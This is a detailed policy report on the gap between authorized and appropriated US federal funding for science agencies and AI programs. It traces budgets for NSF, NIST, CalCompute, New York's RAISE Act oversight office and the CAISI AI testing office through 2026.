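In the same act, Congress appropriated roughly $50 billion over several years for chip manufacturing, so the Commerce Department could start a subsidy program without waiting for annual appropriations. The research agencies received only authorizations, and over the next three years their funding fell about $21 billion short of the authorized amounts.

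The act appropriated a small fund for NSF to train microelectronics workers. It also authorized many times more for the agency, but that money depended on later votes.

The contrast shows that an authorizing law can also provide money if enough members are willing to vote for the cost and the program together, so the gap isn't due to a limit on what such laws can contain. This doesn't mean Congress cared less about research, because members may have thought that companies needed a firm commitment before they would build factories, while research grants could grow year by year.

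The federation estimated that NSF's core research programs had lost more than 15 percent of their purchasing power since 2021, and predicted hundreds fewer awards. The estimate assumed that NSF would spread its 2024 cut evenly, and the prediction came before NSF had decided how to divide the money. Measuring the harm from the shortfall would require counting the awards and then working out what the missing ones would have found, which is much harder.

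Analysts disagree about what the same budget figures imply. According to the Congressional Research Service, some think even small sustained losses hurt science in the long run, while others argue that larger federal budgets have not brought more discoveries. The Service also reports a union official's statement that NSF lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025. NSF's enacted appropriation for that year was the same as the year before, so appropriations figures alone would not reveal such a loss of capacity.

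### When the total rises and the laboratories shrink

NIST's main research account rose 46 percent, from $857.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,249.2 million in fiscal 2026, but its laboratories got less money. The increase came from earmarks, money that Congress directs to named outside projects. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials, separates the earmarks from the laboratory funding (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

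| NIST's main research account | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |

Funding for NIST's laboratories fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6 percent, before inflation. This is the budget line that matters for AI testing, because NIST would fund CAISI from it.

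The same thing happened in the construction account, which rose from $87.8 million to $385.9 million, including $257.9 million for outside building projects. Across all its accounts, NIST's budget grew by 60 percent with earmarks and by 2 percent without them. The 2 percent increase came from repairs and upkeep of NIST's own buildings.

The House bill for 2027 would give the research account $270.8 million more than the President requested, but it would give the laboratories $3.8 million less than the request and 14 percent less than in 2026.

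The federation calculated in 2024 that earmarks had in practice cut core laboratory funding by nearly $100 million. Their effect in 2026 is less clear. Earmarks rose from nothing to $405.3 million while the laboratories lost $13.3 million, so most of the earmarked money must have come from elsewhere in the subcommittee's allocation. Without the earmarks, the subcommittee might have given some of that money to the laboratories, or to another agency it funds, such as the FBI.

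The budget tracker in the American Institute of Physics's *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) excludes earmarks unless it states otherwise. Anyone comparing NIST's total with its authorized sum would need to do the same, because earmarks fund outside projects and would make the gap look smaller.

The Office of Science's appropriation rose from $8.24 billion to $8.4 billion in 2026, but according to the Congressional Research Service, $150 million of the new figure is unused balances from the 2021 infrastructure law. Without those balances, the increase was about $10 million, or roughly 0.1%.

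Agency totals can also obscure increases in particular areas. The President's 2026 request would have cut NSF's budget by more than half, but it included a 3 percent increase for AI research.

### Money without a current authorization

Congress also funds many programs whose authorizations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal 2026 began. It linked 512 of them to appropriations for that year totaling $494 billion, about 26 times what NSF, NIST and the Office of Science received together. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire before the fiscal year ended.

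| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Linked to current appropriations | Sum linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The 2023 figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023*. The number of expired authorizations grew by 31 percent in three years, while their total funding hardly changed. Most of the funding goes to a few large programs. In the 2024 edition, CBO traced $470 billion of the $516 billion to 24 laws. Nearly two thirds of the total went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than ten years earlier, and the oldest had expired in 1980.

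NSF had no authorized funding level from 2014 to 2022. It will have none again from 1 October 2027 unless Congress passes a new law, because the CHIPS and Science Act sets figures only through fiscal 2027. The act authorizes $18.9 billion for that year, and the House bill would provide about $7 billion, or 37 percent of the authorized amount.

The count is less useful for small programs. CBO's analysts read each appropriations act and its accompanying documents, and record a sum only when the wording clearly matches an authorization. In 2026 they found no match for 935 of the expired authorizations. Some of those programs probably never received any money. Others may be running normally on part of a lump sum, as an AI testing office inside NIST might, and CBO could not tell from the text of the act which programs were funded.

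CBO's figures also leave out permanent authorizations and programs that were never authorized. CBO combines many of the separate items in the yearly defense bill and sometimes counts overlapping authorizations twice. It warns that comparisons between years show broad trends rather than precise differences, so the fall from $516 billion to $494 billion may mean little.

### Where the targets came from

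NSF's record gives several reasons to doubt that the authorized sum measures need. In 1989, 1999 and 2011, each at or near the start of a multi-year plan, Congress authorized what the President had requested, to the million dollars. In 2003 it authorized the request plus exactly $500 million. The committees seem to have started from the President's request, which would also help explain why the gap between authorization and funding tends to be small in the first year of a plan.

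The COMPETES targets for later years came from a decision to double budgets. A 2005 report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended doubling federal spending on basic research in seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting the Doubling Effort*. In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed doubling selected accounts at the three agencies in ten years. The 2007 law set a pace that would double budgets in seven years, and the 2010 law slowed it to about eleven.

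Starting from a budget of $7 billion, five years on the seven-year path would lead to $11.5 billion, while five years at the slower rate, about 6.3 percent a year, would lead to $9.5 billion. An agency that received $9.5 billion would have a gap of $2 billion under the first plan and no gap under the second, even though its laboratories and work would be the same.

By 2012 the President's plans fell short of even the slower path. The Congressional Research Service's *America COMPETES 2010 and the FY2013 Budget* reports that he requested 4.1 percent growth for the accounts that Congress had meant to double.

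A target set as a multiple of last year's budget shows how much faster Congress wanted an agency to grow, but very little about what its duties cost. Doubling may still have been a sensible goal. Its supporters worried that the United States was losing its lead in science, and the goal was easy to explain and defend. A new AI testing office has no previous budget to multiply, so its sponsors have to set their figure some other way, and a shortfall against that figure means little until someone has checked how they set it.

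## What became of the AI programs that statutes created

NSF, NIST and the Energy Department funded AI research before any law required them to. Since 2020, Congress, California and New York have passed statutes creating specific AI programs and offices. For each one, we can compare what the law required with who paid for it and what exists now.

### The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act

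Congress put this act inside the annual defense bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 after both chambers overrode President Trump's veto. The act only authorized nearly $6.5 billion over five years, though a technology vendor's blog post, DLT's *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2021), reported that it "provides" the money. The table gives the two largest sums, in millions of dollars, from the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the chapter that holds most of the act.

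| Fiscal year | NSF, AI research and education | Energy Department, AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.00 | 200.00 |
| 2022 | 911.40 | 214.00 |
| 2023 | 956.97 | 228.98 |
| 2024 | 1,004.82 | 245.00 |
| 2025 | 1,055.06 | 262.16 |
| Total | 4,796.25 | 1,150.14 |

NSF's figure rises by 5 percent a year and the Energy Department's by 7 percent, so the drafters probably chose a first-year sum and applied a growth rate. The two columns total $5.95 billion. NIST's share would make up much of the rest of DLT's total. GovForum's *NDAA FY21 "National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020" Industry and Funding*, an unofficial summary of the House version, lists $64 million for NIST in the first year. Its first-year figures for NSF and the Energy Department's research program match the enacted text, so the NIST figure is probably right too.

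The sums the act authorized for fiscal 2021 came too late to guide that year's regular appropriations, which Congress had enacted on 27 December 2020, five days before the act became law. This mattered most for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather and oceans agency. The act required it to set up an AI center and put no end date on that duty, but authorized $10 million for fiscal 2021 only.

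Several other parts of the act specify no amount of funding. The act requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinates AI work across agencies. The office must have "sufficient staff", and other agencies can lend it employees. Each year the White House must send Congress an estimate of the office's costs and a summary of what each agency will contribute, so the office depends on other agencies' budgets.

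The act also created a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee of outside experts, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints to advise the President. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) notes that the committee must have a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. The only money the act mentions for the committee is for members' travel expenses.

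Another program funds AI research institutes, mostly at universities, through five-year awards. The act requires NSF to establish it only "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose". NSF had already announced its first AI institutes in August 2020, four months before the act became law. The act therefore gave a legal basis to institutes that NSF was already funding from its general research money.

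NIST has carried out the duties it received under the 2020 act, which Inside Global Tech summarizes as supporting standards for AI. The act also required a framework for managing AI risks, which the Energy Department's own policies must follow, and NIST published it in January 2023. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed NIST to continue its AI work. NIST finished the framework, one of the 2020 act's main products, without the growth that Congress had authorized for the agency, and its AI staff worked from the same laboratory budget as everyone else there.

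The act authorized yearly sums for NSF and the Energy Department only through fiscal 2025. Both agencies are still legally required to fund AI research, but the act no longer sets an amount. The initiative ends on 1 January 2031. The Code doesn't show whether the coordinating office or the advisory committee is active today. It requires "sufficient staff" for the office but doesn't record how many people work there.

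### The National AI Research Resource

University researchers often can't afford the computing power that AI companies use. To address this, the 2020 act created a task force to study a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power, data and software tools.

The task force had twelve members, four each from federal agencies, universities and private organizations. Members from outside government received travel expenses but no pay, and agencies lent it staff. It had a year to deliver an interim report and another six months for a final one, and it had to dissolve 90 days after the final report. The law required the final plan to cover how federal money and private partnerships would sustain the resource. Full compliance with the law would still produce only a report, because it authorized no money to build the resource.

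NSF opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024, although no statute authorized the resource itself. Other federal agencies and technology companies contributed much of the computing. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public computing cluster in California, estimates the pilot's capacity at about 3.77 exaflops, roughly what 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and calls this insufficient for national research needs. The coalition has an interest in that conclusion, but even by its estimate the pilot provides substantial computing capacity.

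Donated computing is hard to compare with an appropriation, partly because its dollar value depends on the rental price assumed. If a company lends 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, the gift is worth $1.4 million at $2 an hour and $3.6 million at $5, although the researchers get the same machines. The gift might also have cost the company very little if it had no other customer for the chips that month. Donors decide what to offer and can withdraw it without a legislative vote.

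In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29-0 for a bill that would put the resource into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. If the bill became law, the resource would still need an appropriation, but NSF could no longer end it simply by choosing to, as it has been able to since the pilot began.

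At the same session, the committee approved a bill on CAISI and several other bills that would give NIST new work. NIST would write guidelines for making federal data usable in AI training, run a pilot on documenting AI models, support research on the origin of digital content, track AI flaws and improve measurement of data centers' energy and water use. If Congress passed all of these bills without new money, NIST would have to pay for the work from its shrinking laboratory budget.

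Obernolte is also working on a broader draft with Representative Lori Trahan. It would put both CAISI and the research resource into law and override many state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it could also weaken the state programs described below.

### CalCompute in California

California's legislature first tried to create a public computing cluster called CalCompute in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that requires large AI developers to publish safety information and includes a section on CalCompute.

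That section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design a cluster but does not itself build one. The state's Secretary of Government Operations would appoint eight members, the Speaker of the Assembly three and the Senate Rules Committee three. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should run it and where the money could come from. It then dissolves.

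The last subdivision makes the whole section "operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". A California institute created with the wording Congress used for its AI institutes would at least exist in law while it waited for money. Under this clause, even the consortium's duty to write a report has no force until the legislature appropriates money. The section also lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute, but that permission depends on the same appropriation, so a donor can't bring the section into force.

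The rest of SB 53 doesn't depend on this condition. For example, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes an unconditional duty on the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way to report serious AI incidents. That office already exists and must carry out the duty even if it gets no extra money, whereas the consortium starts only if it is funded.

In March 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition listed the appropriation as pending and the appointments as waiting for it. The state's 2026-27 budget, adopted that summer, probably did not change this. *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), by the legislature's fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, lists about $5.7 billion in discretionary choices from that budget, some as small as $200,000. The list includes $5.3 million for stadium lighting at UC Berkeley but nothing for CalCompute.

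The list covers only the General Fund, California's main account, so it would miss money from a special fund or a separate bill. It is still good evidence, because small new university projects are the kind of item it records. The state did fund other AI work. StateScoop, a news site about state government technology, reported $560,000 for modernization and helping procurement staff buy generative AI.

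Starting CalCompute's planning would cost little, since the members are unpaid and the clause sets no minimum. Building the cluster would cost far more, and legislators can't know how much until the consortium reports. They may have been reluctant to start a project of unknown cost. A clause like this also suits what Mayhew called position taking. Legislators could have had both motives, and the text of the law doesn't show which mattered more.

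If the legislature provides money in 2027, the section will take effect after its reporting deadline has passed, so lawmakers would probably have to amend the date as well.

New York took a different route to public computing by creating its program in the state budget, so the program did not have to wait for funding in a later budget. LegiScan's *NY A08808* (2024) describes a budget law that established the Empire AI research program and consortium and allowed the state university at Buffalo to lease land for its computing center. The UC CalCompute Coalition describes Empire AI as a $400 million consortium.

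### New York's RAISE Act and its oversight office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

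The office receives reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours and, every three months, large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI. It can write regulations and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. From January 2028, it must also report on the incidents to the governor and legislature.

Large developers pay for this. They are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires the department to charge them "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs such as overhead. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also describes the office as funded by fees on developers.

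The fee covers whatever the office costs, and the provision doesn't set a budget. As a hypothetical example, if the office cost $6 million a year and four companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1.5 million. If one fell below the revenue threshold, the other three would owe $2 million each, and the office would still collect $6 million.

New York's constitution still requires the legislature to appropriate the money the department collects through assessments before the department can spend it. But legislators don't have to take that money from schools or roads, which removes one of the usual reasons to refuse. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division with its own fees, which the division could have used "only upon appropriation by the Legislature". The division was never created.

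New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) was operating by autumn 2026, though it was small. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, whom Governor Hochul named deputy director in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

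The department had to hire Gilman and build the portal before the law took effect. It may have drawn on its existing budget until the first assessments came in, which a new office without a parent agency could not have done. Other department staff may also be working for DIGIT part-time, so the office may be larger than the one full-time hire announced.

The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that the state opened a third body that month, a research center that will study whether AI systems are safe and secure. The developers' fees pay for administering the RAISE Act and would not necessarily cover the enforcement unit or the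 research center, so any total of New York's spending on AI oversight would need to count the three separately.

### Three outcomes that look alike in a budget

Legislators funded NSF's AI program under the 2020 act and the National AI Research Resource but not CalCompute, though a search of the appropriations laws might turn up no separate line for any of the three.

| Outcome | Example | Who pays | Who could end or prevent the work |
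|---|---|---|---|
| Never funded | CalCompute's consortium | Nobody | The legislature, by continuing to provide nothing |
| Funded under another name | NSF's AI research; NIST's AI standards work | The agency, from a general account | The agency's leaders, by spending the money on other research |
| Run on donated resources | The National AI Research Resource pilot | Agencies and companies that lend computing | The donors, or NSF |

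New York's office belongs in none of these rows, because it has a source of money that its own law created.

These programs need different kinds of help. An appropriation of almost any size would start CalCompute's consortium. NSF's AI research already has money, so a supporter would want the appropriations act or explanatory statement to set a minimum for it. For the research resource, the most useful step might be to replace some donated computing with computing that NSF controls.

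A program can also use free labor or computing and still draw on agencies' general accounts. The task force that planned the research resource had unpaid members and borrowed staff, but the lending agencies paid those staff from general accounts. Similarly, NSF has to pay its own employees to run the pilot even when the computing is free.

The wording of a statute is enough to classify some programs. Under the CalCompute clause, the section has no force without an appropriation, and the RAISE Act provision makes developers liable for the office's costs. Answering other questions requires hiring records, grant lists or contracts. For instance, the 2020 act requires the creation of an office, but that doesn't establish that anyone works there.

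Programs created by statute are also a biased sample of AI programs. NSF started the research resource pilot without a statute creating it, and CAISI began the same way. A search of statutes would have missed both but found a California consortium with no members. A list drawn only from statutes will therefore tend to exaggerate how often AI programs come to nothing.

### Following the money through a lump sum

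Congress authorized $1,055 million for the National Science Foundation's (NSF) AI work in fiscal 2025, but NSF has no appropriation account for AI, so the funding gap is hard to calculate. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists five accounts, for research, large equipment, agency operations, the inspector general and the National Science Board. It lists AI instead as one of seven "NSF-wide investments".

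Suppose NSF gives a university team $2 million to study how to protect image-recognition software from attack. The money comes from NSF's research account, through the part of the agency that handles computer science. NSF could reasonably count the grant as AI, cybersecurity or both. If it counts the grant under both, it adds $4 million to the combined totals, although it has spent only $2 million.

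An agency could even close the whole gap by reclassifying existing work. Suppose Congress authorizes $868 million for AI and an agency spends $600 million on projects it labels AI. If the agency decides that $268 million of its existing work on robotics and statistics also counts, it meets its target on paper without funding any additional projects. An agency could also widen its gap by adopting a stricter definition of AI.

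To reach the authorized figure in fiscal 2025, NSF would have had to spend almost 12 percent of its $9.06 billion budget on AI research and education. That is possible for an agency that made AI a priority. If NSF did reach the figure while its budget stayed flat, the money came at the expense of other fields.

The account structure can change too. NSF's final plan for 2024 listed science education on a separate line, but the 2027 request includes it in the research account. The 2020 act's sum for NSF covers both research and education, so a researcher comparing those years would first have to make sure the figures cover the same activities.

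AI funding at the Energy Department is harder still to trace. The 2020 act requires the department's AI program to coordinate work across the Office of Science, four offices for particular kinds of energy, a cybersecurity office and an agency that funds high-risk projects. Each can pay for AI research with money that Congress gave it for broader purposes. At NIST, all AI work is funded within the line for laboratory programs, unless an explanatory statement lists part of it separately.

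The 2020 act requires the government's interagency AI committee to send Congress a yearly report on the initiative's budget, broken down by department. These reports are the best place to start tracking spending, because the agencies know which grants they made. But the agencies decide what counts as AI, and the act allows several of them to support the same research institute. Unless they agree on which one reports each dollar, the combined total will exceed what they spent.

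## The funding history of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Congress has specified funding every year since fiscal 2024 for NIST's AI testing office, now called CAISI, but it has never passed a law that creates the office, sets out its duties or authorizes appropriations for it. This reverses the usual gap, in which legislatures authorize an institution but don't fund it, as happened with CalCompute.

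### Ten million dollars a year

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute to carry out part of it. The order could assign work to NIST but could not provide money for that work. The President's budget request for fiscal 2024 included nothing for the institute because he had sent it to Congress in March 2023, before the institute existed.

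Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who had led the Senate's discussions of AI, made the first request for funding. In a letter to the appropriators, they asked for $10 million to establish the institute, according to the law firm Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress directed that amount to the institute for fiscal 2024. It provided the same amount in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

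The sum that the senators proposed for setting up the office became its yearly budget. President Biden requested an extra $47.7 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but Congress continued the 2024 funding levels, so NIST got none of the increase.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for the office | President's request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing, since the office did not yet exist | $10 million |
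| 2025 | Nothing | $47.7 million more for all NIST AI work | $10 million |
| 2026 | Nothing | A cut in NIST's total to $830 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | Nothing so far | $27 million | Stopgap funding until 11 December 2026 |

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the office was set up to serve. The office continued and was renamed that June. NIST had its own AI duties under the 2020 act, so it could lawfully keep paying for the work.

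President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, so CAISI had no guaranteed minimum. The Senate Commerce Committee's statement welcoming the act, *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, describes the same provision as making $10 million available.

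NIST's budget documents list CAISI's base funding as $11 million, a little above the maximum, so the agency seems to have added some of its general AI money.

CAISI's one other source of funds was a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to help agencies update their computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates CAISI's total 2026 funding at about $15 million by splitting the loan evenly over two years, which may be an approximation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for computer modernization in fiscal 2025 and none in its figures for 2026. The transfer may have been part of the loan, although the entry doesn't name the project. When the loan ran out, CAISI would lose a third of Transformer's 2026 total.

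The budget submission lists 93 positions for the whole AI line in 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff. CAISI has about a fifth of that line's money, so it can account for only some of those staff.

Transformer points out that none of CAISI's duties are set out in law. These duties include managing voluntary agreements under which AI companies let the government test their models, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. A commerce secretary could therefore give the work to another office or end it without asking Congress, and no AI company has to cooperate.

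### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. NIST's submission would add $16.053 million to the base of $11 million, for a total of about $27 million. Two months later, Gates and Szakal showed an increase of $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

Both figures come from the same request, which would raise NIST's whole AI line by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), divides the increase into $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million in adjustments to the existing budget, mostly for higher pay and prices. The slides credited the whole increase to CAISI, but the $16.053 million figure is better because the adjustments cover all of NIST's AI work.

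According to NIST, $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, and the other $5 million for research on the most advanced models and publishing evaluations of them. The $11 million for testing is separate from the existing base, which is also $11 million.

| Use of the increase | $ million |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | 5.08 |
| Research contracts | 2.96 |
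| Other services | 2.71 |
| Communications and utilities | 1.92 |
| Equipment | 1.83 |
| Grants | 0.83 |
| Everything else | 0.72 |
| Total | 16.05 |

Less than a third would go to staff. The request includes 34 new positions, among them AI research scientists and specialists in offensive hacking, with an average salary of about $145,500. NIST assumed it would take time to fill them, so it budgeted for 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Employing all 34 for a full year would cost another $1.2 million in salaries, which would have to come from a later increase or from the other items in the table.

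According to the submission, NIST planned to publish 54 reports on tests of advanced models over five years with the increase and 23 without it. With the increase, the number would grow from eight in 2027 to 12 a year from 2029 onward. Without it, the number would grow from four to five a year over the same period.

The President's budget request would expand only one of NIST's laboratory programs, AI, and cut $145 million from the others, including $52.9 million from basic measurement science, $29.5 million from quantum technology and $20.4 million from biotechnology. To fund CAISI at the requested level and reject those cuts, Congress would have to give NIST's laboratories more money than the President asked for.

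### The House and Senate bills

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations and companies wrote to the House appropriators to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI. Unlike the four senators in 2024, they did not name a sum. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

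In the report on that bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) allots "up to" $15 million to CAISI, which is 50 percent more than in 2026 and $12 million less than the request. The sum must also cover a new program of grants for hardware security and ways to verify where AI chips are, but the committee did not say how much should go to the grants. If they took $5 million, CAISI would have $10 million for everything else, the same as in 2024. As with earmarks, CAISI's total funding would then rise without adding to its own capacity to test models, although NIST might learn something useful about chips.

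The report would also give NIST other AI work without separate funding. Within 180 days, NIST would have to write a voluntary framework for securing AI systems in federal agencies and guidance on the risks of openly released models. It would have to find or develop AI resources for small businesses as well.

By contrast, the committee set funding for quantum research at "not less than" the 2026 level, which NIST lists as $90 million, although the President requested only $62 million. The $28 million difference is slightly more than the entire $27 million requested for CAISI. Since the bill provides less for NIST's laboratories than the President requested, this choice probably helps explain why CAISI did not get the full amount.

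A statute may also have helped quantum research. The committee's report directs NIST to carry out the activities that a 2018 law on quantum research authorized, while CAISI has no such law for a committee to cite. But this contrast is only weak evidence that a statute protects a budget, because quantum research at NIST is also older and much larger and has more established supporters. The 2018 law also did not stop the President from proposing a cut.

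The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill totals $81.06 billion, about $3.8 billion more than the House bill, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which also expresses general support for AI research at NIST. The committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and gives no separate figure for CAISI.

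The House total for NIST is higher, at $1.3 billion, but falls to just over $1.0 billion without earmarks. The larger Senate bill therefore provides little, if any, additional money for NIST's own work, and most of its extra money goes elsewhere.

### A statute with a $20 million limit

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI its first statute. Representative Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, Roll Call reported. It also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST and give it more powers and money.

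The authorized sum would stay at $20 million for six years. If prices rose 3 percent a year, that amount in 2032 would buy what about $17.3 million buys in 2027. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the office may hire. Obernolte proposed removing this limit but withdrew the proposal, acknowledging that the right number wasn't yet clear. If the limit stays and proves too low, a larger appropriation could pay for computing and contracts but not for many more of the experts the office most needs.

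Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Accounts differ on what happened next, but Roll Call and FedScoop both report that he offered an amendment in committee to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because no one could yet know how much CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that lawmakers tried to authorize closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule stopped their amendments before anyone formally introduced them. According to Transformer, the rule prevents a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI.

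Both accounts could be partly right. Members of Congress often present an amendment to make a point and withdraw it before a vote, and Obernolte may have done so because he knew the higher figure could not go forward. Other members may have dropped their own amendments before the session. The two reports of a public meeting are better evidence of whether Obernolte offered an amendment at all than an account of private talks.

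The ceiling that Transformer describes is harder to explain. House rules limit appropriations to authorized sums, but they allow a bill to authorize more than appropriators are willing to spend. The ceiling is therefore more likely to be a condition that House leaders or committee chairmen set before they will let a bill advance. Brian Babin, the Science Committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher level but wanted to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He seems to have expected a larger sum to cause trouble later.

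If so, the usual explanations for inflated authorizations don't fit this bill. Its sponsor thought the office needed about $100 million and could have won easy praise by announcing that amount, yet the bill's figure is lower than the President's request for the first year.

If H.R. 9363 became law, its low authorization could become an obstacle to funding CAISI, mainly because appropriators who wanted to refuse $27 million could point out that Congress had settled on $20 million. Any House member could also object to the extra $7 million if an appropriations bill contained $27 million specifically for CAISI. In practice, though, Congress names CAISI's sum in a report or explanatory statement, so the bill would contain nothing to strike out, and the House could also waive the objection.

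The statute would also create a gap between authorized and appropriated funding without reducing the money the office receives. The table shows every possible appropriation as a share of each of the two authorized sums under discussion.

| Appropriation for CAISI | Share of a $20 million authorization | Share of a $100 million authorization |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, as in 2026 | 50% | 10% |
| $15 million, the most under the House report | 75% | 15% |
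| $27 million, as requested | 135% | 27% |

With $15 million, CAISI would have more money than Congress has ever given it, whichever sum the law authorized.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would do more to change CAISI's legal position, because an administration that wanted to abolish the office would have to get Congress to repeal the law or leave a legal duty unfulfilled.

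### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, the broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also authorize $100 million for CAISI. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and give it the new job of licensing and supervising private organizations that audit AI models. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

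The $100 million is hard to compare with CAISI's present budget because it would pay for work that the office doesn't do now. To license auditors, CAISI would have to set standards for them, review applications and investigate complaints, on top of testing models. FedScoop reported that Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 was also meant to reflect the extra work that Congress expected of the office.

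Moving CAISI out of NIST would affect its funding even if the authorized sum stayed the same. A separate office could have its own line in the appropriations act, which would be easier to track and harder for NIST to divert. That line would also be easier to cut, and the office could no longer rely on a parent agency to top up its funds, as NIST seems to have done in 2026. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, including Energy, which has supercomputers and national security laboratories. They worry that the Commerce Department's main mission, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety work.

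The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in summer 2026. Most Democrats thought its override of state AI laws was too broad, and in Transformer's judgment their objection left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass parts of it as separate bills, so the statute for CAISI no longer depends on the dispute over state laws.

The bills also compete with many others for Congress's time. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

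### The stopgap and the next Congress

CAISI began fiscal 2027 on a stopgap, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, which runs to 11 December 2026. At a yearly rate of $10 million, CAISI's funding for the 72 days from 1 October to that date comes to about $2 million, compared with $5.3 million at the requested rate. CAISI can't count on the 34 new positions while the stopgap lasts.

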